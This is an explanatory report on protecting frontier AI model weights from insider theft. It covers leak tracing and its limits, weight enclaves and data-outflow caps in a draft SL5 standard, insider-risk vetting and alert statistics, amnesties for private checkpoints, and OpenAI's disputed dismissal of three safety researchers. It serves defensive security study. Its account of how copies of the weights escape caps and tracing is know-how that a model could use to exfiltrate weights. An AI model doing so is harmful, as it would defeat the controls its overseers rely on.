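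Putting a different mark in each recipient's copy may deter people who know about it, and has little effect on users if the changes to the file are small. The mark identifies the recipient whose copy leaked, who may not be the person who leaked it. Two recipients could compare their files, find where they differ and alter those places. Inside a lab, staff who load the same central copy would all have the same mark, so tracing a leak would depend on the access logs.

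A stolen model is harder to recognise when the thief keeps the file private and sells access to it. Many watermarks for AI-written text will not help, because the software that chooses each token adds them, and the thief can run the weights with different software. According to the 2025 study by Rinberg and colleagues, even the watermarking schemes that carry the most information fit only about one bit into each block of text. A block must contain roughly 128 bits of unpredictability, so it may be several sentences long.

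A developer can also compare the suspicious service's answers with those of its own model. The same study describes two 2025 methods that need only the answers to test whether two sets are likely to have come from the same model. However, these methods show only statistical similarity, and a thief can change the answers by fine-tuning the model or adding hidden instructions.

Token-DiFR, a 2025 method developed alongside this work, is much more precise. It compares each token with the one a trusted copy would choose from the same seed. Within 300 tokens, it could distinguish a model from its four-bit version with a score above 0.999, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. This precision is useful for checking a lab's own servers but less useful for tracing a theft, because a thief will not provide the seed and a stolen model compressed to four bits would not match the original.

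### Weight enclaves in the draft SL5 standard

Thiergart and colleagues' draft combines several of these controls. A lab would develop and use its most important models on a network with no outside connection. Systems could read those models' weights only inside smaller isolated areas of the network, called Weight Enclaves. Each enclave would have to fit within one site, and no network could connect two enclaves directly. Hardware would cap how much data could leave, so the weights would stay in even if monitoring failed.

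The draft leaves the size of the cap to each lab and lists it as an open question. It assumes the weights are much larger than the output people need. To stay under the cap, a lab could discard the model's written reasoning and send out only the final answer, or combine the results of many experiments before releasing them.

Only tested and signed code may run in an enclave, and researchers may not write and run code there interactively. This would stop someone from typing a quick command to copy a checkpoint. But a researcher who tries 20 small variations of an experiment in a day would need 20 hours of testing and signing if each variation took an hour. She might get approval for one very flexible program and send it each new experiment as data. She could then run almost anything, although the lab's records would show a single signed program. To prevent this, reviewers would have to reject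 programs that flexible and offer a faster way to approve small changes.

Transfers above the outbound limit have to travel on encrypted physical media, such as portable drives. A lab might need such transfers to set up a model at a second site or to train one model at several sites. The draft speculates that couriers could carry updates between sites once a day. If each update were two terabytes, a daily drive would move as much data as a 185-megabit-per-second connection running continuously.

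The drives are therefore an approved way round the strictest control in the design, and the lab has to know where each one is. The draft calls for "appropriate physical safeguards" but sets out no procedure. Under a sensible procedure, staff would record every drive's serial number, send the key by a different route, have two people sign for the drive at each end, and destroy or erase it after use. An unrecorded spare, made in case the first drive failed in transit, would be the kind of unauthorised copy that the enclave is meant to prevent. The records must also be accurate, as the 2004 shutdown at Los Alamos showed.

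RAND's earlier proposal for SL5 is stricter about removable media. It would let no more than 50 gigabytes a month leave the isolated network by any route, and each disc could hold at most a hundredth of the weights. Somebody stealing a one-terabyte model would have to carry out at least 100 discs. RAND makes an exception for moving the weights, but only inside the sealed device that did not yet exist. The draft's encrypted drives are more practical because a lab can buy them now, but their security depends much more on the people who handle the drives and the keys.

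An enclave would suit a lab that uses its best model mainly for its own research, which is the case the draft is written for. The network has no public services, so a lab that wanted to sell access to the same model would need another arrangement. The standard is only at version 0.1 and is expected to be revised substantially.

### What the labs say they do

Public statements give only a rough idea of which controls labs have. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) listed the controls a typical frontier lab might have, using public material from Anthropic and OpenAI and research on controlling AI systems. For weights and other sensitive resources, they assume some combination of limits on outgoing data, approval by several people, hardware security keys, segmented networks and central monitoring. They warn that some items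 are their own reasonable assumptions and that not every developer will have all of these controls.

The list therefore does not show that either company has a particular control, or how strict it is. "Limits on outgoing data" could mean a cap that would delay a theft by 20 years or by a day. OpenAI says it keeps weights out of its shared code repository, but the checkpoint that its staff overlooked for six days in July 2026 suggests its register of models in use was incomplete.

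Google DeepMind's position is less clear still. Carlucci and colleagues used its *Frontier Safety Framework* and the equivalent policies from Anthropic and OpenAI to study how labs say they govern AI systems, but they did not name the framework as a source for the list of controls. The evidence does not support ranking the three companies. Thiergart and colleagues thank security leaders from Anthropic and OpenAI and a former security chief of Google DeepMind for contributing to the draft SL5 standard, but add that this does not imply endorsement. These acknowledgements are also not evidence that any of the three companies has built an enclave.

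Carlucci and colleagues found that published policies describe access controls and monitoring in some detail but seldom identify who writes the rules these systems enforce. This matters because people tend to loosen limits under pressure. If a manager raises a team's data quota by 10% every month to help it meet deadlines, the quota will more than triple in a year. A reviewer who sees only the latest request may find each increase reasonable. Someone at the lab may well be responsible for tracking the total increase, but outsiders cannot tell from the published policies.

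Anthropic has in the past excluded sophisticated insiders from its stated threat model. It issued a new version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in 2026, and whether the exclusion still applies is unconfirmed. Such an exclusion limits what a company claims to withstand, but the company can still have controls on its staff. A closed port or a missing read permission would stop both a well-meaning researcher and a spy who had only the same access.

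## Insider-risk programmes and approved alternatives to workarounds

Even with technical controls, some people can still copy a model, because somebody has to run the central store, approve new copies and hold the keys. Organisations manage the risk from these people, and from everyone else with access, through an insider-risk programme, a set of procedures that runs from hiring to departure. A good programme may catch a thief, but a researcher whose disk is full needs an approved place to put her checkpoint.

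### From hiring to departure

Two American guides describe the usual practice: the *Insider Threat Mitigation Guide* (2020) from CISA, the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency, and the *Common Sense Guide to Mitigating Insider Threats* from the CERT Division at Carnegie Mellon University. Both cover careless staff as well as malicious ones. The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues applies similar ideas to AI labs and builds on security controls from NIST, the US standards agency.

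The draft assigns every job in a lab one of five sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5, according to how much access the job gives to the most important models and the systems that protect them. These levels are separate from SL1 to SL5, which rank a lab's defences. SenL-1 and SenL-2 carry the same obligations, and each higher level adds more.

| Level | Checks and monitoring | What the employee agrees to |
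|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 (ordinary company access) | Basic background checks, repeated every 18 months; periodic criminal-record checks and account audits | Confidentiality, and acceptance of monitoring |
| SenL-2 | Periodic criminal-record checks and account audits | The same as SenL-1 |
| SenL-3 | Deeper than SenL-2 | Reporting foreign contacts; limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Interviews with the employee and with referees | Two-person authorisation; giving notice of travel |
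| SenL-5 (custodians of the weights) | The same interviews; intensive monitoring; fresh checks every 13 months | Special rules for custodians; restrictions after leaving |

Everyone fills in a disclosure form modelled on the one the US government uses for security clearances. A company can check the answers only against sources it can legally consult, so Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private vetting is enough against the strongest nation-states. They leave open whether the government will have to help, how to screen foreign citizens to an equivalent standard, and whether privacy laws in California and Illinois make the monitoring impractical.

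Labs recruit many researchers from abroad, so a screening method that works only for Americans would be of limited use. Just Security, a website about national security law, recommends that labs adapt technology control plans. Companies that handle export-controlled technology have used these plans for decades to control what their foreign employees can access. Vetting is a key part of the plans.

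Experts disagree about how much vetting matters compared with other measures. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 20 leaders and specialists to rank what the field should do next. Vetting designed for AI labs was among the priorities but not in the top ten for importance, while confidential computing came fourth. Bunn and Sagan, two scholars of nuclear security, warned in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (2014) against assuming that background checks will solve the problem. The classified cases support this warning, since clearances did not stop any of the four people from making copies.

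Once someone has the job, the programme should give them only the access they need for it, a rule known as least access or least privilege. The draft calls for reviewing each job's level every year and whenever its duties change. A new employee can start before vetting is complete, provided other controls make up for the missing checks.

The draft's physical rules could be hard to follow in practice. Only SenL-5 staff may enter the protected areas unescorted, and at least two authorised people must be there at all times. Everyone else, including SenL-4 staff, needs a continuous SenL-5 escort. But every terminal on the protected network is inside one of these areas. If 200 researchers at lower levels worked there and each escort could watch ten, 20 of the lab's most trusted employees would spend all day escorting them. The lab could promote the researchers to SenL-5, which would weaken the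 point of having a top level, or the escorts might gradually stop watching. At Los Alamos, a similar pressure led an administrator to let workers open racks that were supposed to stay shut.

Monitoring combines computer records with what managers and colleagues notice. The NIST text that the draft reproduces cites "compelling evidence" that some insider crimes follow visible trouble at work, such as a lasting grievance or conflicts with colleagues. Joshua Schulte's dispute at the CIA fits that pattern. Personnel files can therefore help investigators decide which alerts to examine first, but reading them raises serious privacy concerns, and NIST wants lawyers involved.

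A report or an alert should go to a team drawn from information security, personnel security, physical security, human resources and the legal department. The draft lets the team suspend someone's access when warning signs emerge. Waiting for proof gives a thief time to finish, but suspending access on every alert will lock innocent people out of their work and discourage their colleagues from speaking up. The Ding case suggests checking the employee's explanation against the logs the same day, before the team decides whether to suspend access.

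When someone leaves, the lab has to close their accounts, end any open sessions, recover their devices and find their stored copies, but it cannot take back what they know. Pistillo and colleagues point out that CISA counts a "special understanding" of an organisation as part of an insider's access. For example, a former engineer may remember which server has a working USB port, so the lab has to disable the port as well as close the account.

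Even a complete programme has limits. According to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026), leading developers have acknowledged that they cannot yet defend against sophisticated insiders, such as those working with a state's intelligence service. The paper proposes that developers send details of their insider defences to regulators in confidence, because a malicious employee could exploit a published account. This precaution is reasonable, but it would leave outsiders with little evidence about which programmes work.

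### What an alert is worth

Thieves are rare, so even good monitoring software can flag mostly innocent people. Suppose a lab has 5,000 staff, two of whom are stealing model weights, and its software flags 90% of thieves and 1% of everyone else. On average, it will flag 1.8 thieves (90% of two) and about 50 innocent people (1% of 4,998). The chance that a flagged person is a thief is therefore 1.8 ÷ 51.8, or about 3.5%.

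An investigator who treats everyone the software flags as a suspect will be wrong about 28 times for each time she is right. If the software runs every month and its mistakes are independent from one month to the next, it will flag almost 570 innocent people at least once in a year, more than a tenth of the staff.

A second signal can help a lot. Suppose the first signal is an unusual download and the second is an undisclosed outside business, and each flags 90% of thieves and 1% of other staff. If the signals are independent, the result depends on how the lab combines them.

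| When the lab investigates | Innocent people flagged | Thieves flagged, on average | Chance that a flagged person is a thief |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first signal appears | 50 | 1.8 | 3.5% |
| Either signal appears | 99 | 1.98 | 2% |
| Both signals appear | 0.5 | 1.62 | 76% |

Requiring both signals removes nearly all the false alarms, but it raises each thief's chance of escaping notice from 10% to 19%. A lab can reduce this risk by using the first signal to decide whose logs to read quietly, and waiting for the second before it questions anyone or suspends their access.

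The improvement depends on the signals being independent. Large downloads and late-night logins, for instance, may both come from an engineer working to a deadline. If a fifth of the innocent people with the first signal also showed the second, ten of them would trigger both, and the chance that a flagged person was a thief would fall from 76% to about 14%. Two programs that read the same log can easily make the same mistakes. A record from another part of the company, such as a customs or travel declaration, is more likely to add new information.

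Workarounds make a flag much weaker evidence of theft, because the software also flags employees who copy models for convenience. Suppose 200 of the honest employees keep a private checkpoint for this reason, and the software flags 90% of them as well. The lab then has to investigate these 180 people, plus 48 who have copied nothing, to find an average of 1.8 thieves. The chance that a flagged person is a thief drops below 1%. If the lab persuaded nine in ten of the 200 to give up their copies, that chance would rise to about 2.6%, without any change to the software.

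### Removing the reason for the workaround

Staff make private copies to avoid a delay, to get round a rule that does not fit their task, or because they distrust the backups. An employer can address each of these reasons directly. The CERT guide recommends combining the usual monitoring and restrictions with "positive incentives". These are ways of treating staff that make them want to protect the organisation.

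Delay is probably the simplest to reduce. A lab can divide requests by where the file will end up. Moving a checkpoint from one guarded server to another creates little new risk, so software can approve it immediately and record it. Moving a checkpoint anywhere else needs a person's judgement. If 95 of 100 weekly requests are for moves within the guarded systems, two reviewers can each spend half an hour on each of the other five, or five hours a week in total. They could still answer the same day and would be less tempted to approve requests without reading them.

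Some tasks will still not fit the rules, such as debugging a fault that appears only on a type of machine outside the central store. An exception can let a researcher do this work openly. It should name the person, the checkpoint, the machine and the purpose, and end on a fixed date. Software should enforce that date, for example by destroying the key to an encrypted copy, because people forget to clean up. A lab that grants ten permanent exceptions a month will have 240 after two years. If each exception instead expires after 30 days, the lab will have about ten at any time, few enough for one person to keep track of.

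The researcher should be able to renew an exception, but she should have to give a new reason each time. If she renews it every month for six months, the security team knows the approved system lacks something she needs.

A lab could let staff who distrust the backups choose which checkpoints to keep and practise restoring them. The researcher who wanted the model from its third week of training could then mark that checkpoint before the automatic clean-up deleted it, restore it to a guarded server and check that it loads. Keeping 50 such checkpoints of two terabytes each would take 100 terabytes, which would cost $2,000 a month at an assumed monthly price of $20 per terabyte. That is a trivial sum for a company that spends tens of millions on training. The copies would need the same protection as the rest of the store, which would add to the cost, but the lab would know they exist.

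A lab also needs a safe way for staff to declare unauthorised copies that already exist. An employee would report what she copied, when, where she kept it and who else could reach it. The security team would then check her account against the logs, delete the copy and look for traces in snapshots and laptop backups. In return, the lab would promise in writing not to discipline her, provided she came forward before anyone asked and had not passed the copy on. The team should also ask why she made it, since other staff may have made copies for the same reason.

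No AI lab appears to have published figures on whether any of these measures reduces the number of stray copies. The interview studies of ordinary offices make a reduction plausible, because employees so often blamed slow or unworkable systems for their workarounds, but those studies did not test the remedies. Few staff at the Dutch services firm used the online desk where they could ask for new tools, so opening an approval route may not be enough to get a lab's staff to use it.

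A lab could test whether approved alternatives reduce unauthorised copying by giving half its research teams same-day approvals and self-service backups for six months, then searching all the teams' machines for unregistered checkpoints. The search would miss copies on disconnected drives, and some researchers would change teams during the trial, but the result would still be better evidence than anything now public.

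### What a thief could do with an amnesty

A promise not to punish people who declare copies could protect thieves. A thief who fears discovery might declare a checkpoint, say she needed it for an experiment, and keep a second copy at home. Linwei Ding gained time in much the same way when he made a partial admission to Google.

A declaration should therefore start a check of the logs, and the amnesty should cover only what the employee has truthfully declared. If investigators find a transfer in the logs that she left out, she loses the protection and they can use her false statement. A careful thief would do better to stay silent, and so would gain nothing from the amnesty.

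Giving staff a safe way to admit they hold private copies may help expose a thief. In a hypothetical lab where 202 people hold private copies and two of them are thieves, the chance that any one holder is a thief is about 1%. If 180 of the honest holders come forward and the thieves don't, 22 holders are left and the chance rises to about 9%. Those who keep quiet also lose their most believable excuse, that they had no safe way to admit having a copy.

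Repeated amnesties would be less effective. If a lab announces one every spring, a researcher can keep an unauthorised copy all winter and declare it in time. A standing rule avoids this by allowing a single longer period for clearing up old copies, then requiring staff to declare any new copy within a short time, such as seven days of making it.

Exceptions pose a harder problem, because a thief can apply for one. Someone allowed to keep a checkpoint on an outside machine for 30 days can copy it again in a few minutes, and the exception's expiry date won't remove that second copy. The reviewer should therefore first look for a way to meet the need without releasing the file, such as connecting the outside machine to the guarded servers, and should require a second person's approval for any exception that does release it. A thief who got an exception would still have an opportunity to steal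 the checkpoint, but there would be a record of her name, the checkpoint and the date. She would leave no such record if she copied it secretly in a lab where hundreds of others were doing the same.

Some copies should be excluded from any amnesty's promise of leniency, whatever the motive. If an employee mistakenly puts the newest model on a public website, the lab needs to know within minutes, and it may reasonably decide that she should no longer handle weights. It can revoke her access without treating her as a criminal, and it should explain this distinction to staff in advance.

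### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Employees can follow a rule on sharing information only if they know which sharing is approved. OpenAI and three of its safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, disagree about where approved sharing ends. The company dismissed the three around the start of October 2026, accusing them of mishandling sensitive information. The public accusations concern messages, documents and email, and none involves copying model weights.

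Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a republished Wall Street Journal report, describes the events before the dismissals. On 1 September, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. Its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some had turned on disappearing messages in chats with Ryan Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Greenblatt was then chief scientist at Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety. A week later OpenAI dismissed all three researchers.

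OpenAI first said that the three safety researchers it fired had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. The researchers published a letter of protest, and on 9 October the company's research leaders replied that an investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". They denied that OpenAI had dismissed anyone for raising concerns. In the same statement, quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, they promised to remain "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes.

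The researchers deny sharing confidential information outside the company or being the source of the leak. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its short-term corporate interests, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*. The table lists the reasons each researcher says the company gave them, drawn from the Hindustan Times article and The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).

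| Researcher | Reason he or she reports hearing | His or her reply |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | He dealt with an outside group through "unsanctioned channels" | Talking to METR, which was investigating the Hugging Face incident, was his job; nobody gave him details or put anything in writing |
| Balesni | He talked too much to outside safety organisations | OpenAI had authorised him to speak to Greenblatt about a safety proposal, and he removed company secrets before sharing it |
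| Wang | She repeatedly opened an executive's email | She had asked OpenAI nearly a year earlier to remove her access; she opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it |

Responding to some of these points, an OpenAI spokeswoman said that the company had not approved Signal, but that using it was not the only reason for the dismissals. She also said the company had no problem with Wang's access to the email account itself, which leaves it unclear what the problem was. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that, according to the letter, the researchers' outside contacts were coordinated with board members and senior executives. If so, someone in authority knew about at least some of those contacts.

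OpenAI has not disclosed what information it believes the three mishandled, which policies they broke or what the further breach of trust was. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) notes that the company's reply was no more specific. It is also not public whether the investigation found the source of the leak. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that twenty Democratic members of the US House of Representatives wrote to OpenAI on 29 October asking what the three had shared, with whom, and why this justified dismissal. The members asked for answers by 13 November, and it is unclear whether OpenAI gave any.

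The public evidence is too limited to decide between the two accounts. OpenAI has a motive to present a dispute over safety as a security matter, but it may also be unable to describe a leaked secret without revealing it. The researchers know what they sent, though perhaps not everything the investigators found. They have repeated their detailed accounts publicly under their own names, which gives OpenAI an opportunity to contradict them, but so far it has mostly declined to argue over details.

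Korbak called the disappearing messages a "basic security best practice" in Silicon Valley, and they do protect a conversation if somebody later steals the phone. They also prevent an investigator from checking what was in it. On Korbak's account, the practice was close to shadow security. An approved channel that encrypted messages and kept a protected record would have secured the conversation and let an investigator check it. Korbak did use OpenAI's own Slack for part of the work.

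If Wang's account is right, the case also includes a failure to limit access to what staff need, because an employee told her employer that she could read email she had no need to see, and nearly a year later she still could. A security team that removes unwanted access within a day of such a request prevents the mistake and learns that the employee asked.

### Clear limits on sharing with outsiders

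In October 2026, Anthropic agreed to give METR's staff "employee-like access" to its offices and systems, and told its own employees to share information with them except in certain categories, such as the design of its models. An Anthropic researcher who wants to tell METR about a failed safety test can therefore check whether the information falls into one of those categories. She may still be unsure whether a particular detail reveals a model's design, but she only has to ask about that detail.

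OpenAI's restrictions on talking to outside assessors depend more on which employee is speaking. In November it signed agreements with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on the assessment, they may see source code, training data and model checkpoints, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI approves in advance which employees can speak freely to them. If any other employee contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), a repost of an NPR story. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

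Apollo's terms also limit what it can publish. Apollo may report something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a point, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it weakens the conclusions. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi quotes these terms and argues that the programme falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

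These rules are clearer than the ones the three researchers describe, and an employee on the approved list has less reason to fear being accused of leaking. But an employee who isn't on the list cannot approach an assessor privately about her own managers, because OpenAI will find out before she can say much. This protects trade secrets but makes it harder to report the things managers would least like to hear.

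### Unclear rules and the decision to report

Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, argue that if last month's normal conduct is now a reason for dismissal, everyone is "left guessing where the line is". Korbak said former colleagues had told him they were afraid to speak to outsiders or raise concerns. These accounts come from people in a dispute with the company, and nobody has published a survey of OpenAI's staff. But any dismissal whose reasons stay secret, even a justified one, is likely to cause this kind of fear, because colleagues cannot tell which of their own habits to change.

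The same uncertainty would discourage someone from declaring a stray copy. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 2% chance that the lab will find her checkpoint and dismiss her if she stays silent, and a 10% chance that it will dismiss her if she declares it. Silence then looks five times safer. The lab could change her mind by raising the chance of detection above 10%, which may be expensive. It could also put its promise in writing and keep it, until she believes that declaring the copy carries less than a 2% chance of dismissal. A general assurance that good-faith mistakes will be forgiven may not be enough if she has just watched three colleagues leave without a written explanation.

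Staff also stop reporting concerns when nothing happens in response. According to Constantin, the House members' letter cites The New York Times for the claim that two OpenAI employees warned executives months before the Hugging Face incident that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models in tests. The executives reportedly replied that testing had to move quickly so the models could ship on time. UA.News' *OpenAI employees warned of security gaps for years*, a second-hand account of an NDTV article, adds that employees had complained to the board about internal security before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022. A lab can give staff a reason to keep reporting by telling each person who raises a concern what it decided and why, even when it decides to do nothing.

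Whether whistleblower laws protect someone who discloses confidential material depends largely on who receives it. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects someone who reveals a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of the law. A California law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, protects certain safety staff who report catastrophic risks to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities or to responsible people inside the company. Neither law lists an independent safety group as a recipient. An employee who sends a secret design to such a group may therefore have less protection than one who sends it to a prosecutor, even if the group would understand the design better.

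A lab's confidentiality agreement should name these protected routes, so that an employee with a serious concern does not have to choose between staying silent and leaking. The agreement can still forbid private copies of a model. An employee who wanted to show a regulator that managers ignored a failed safety test would need the test results and the emails about them, but would hardly ever need the model's weights.
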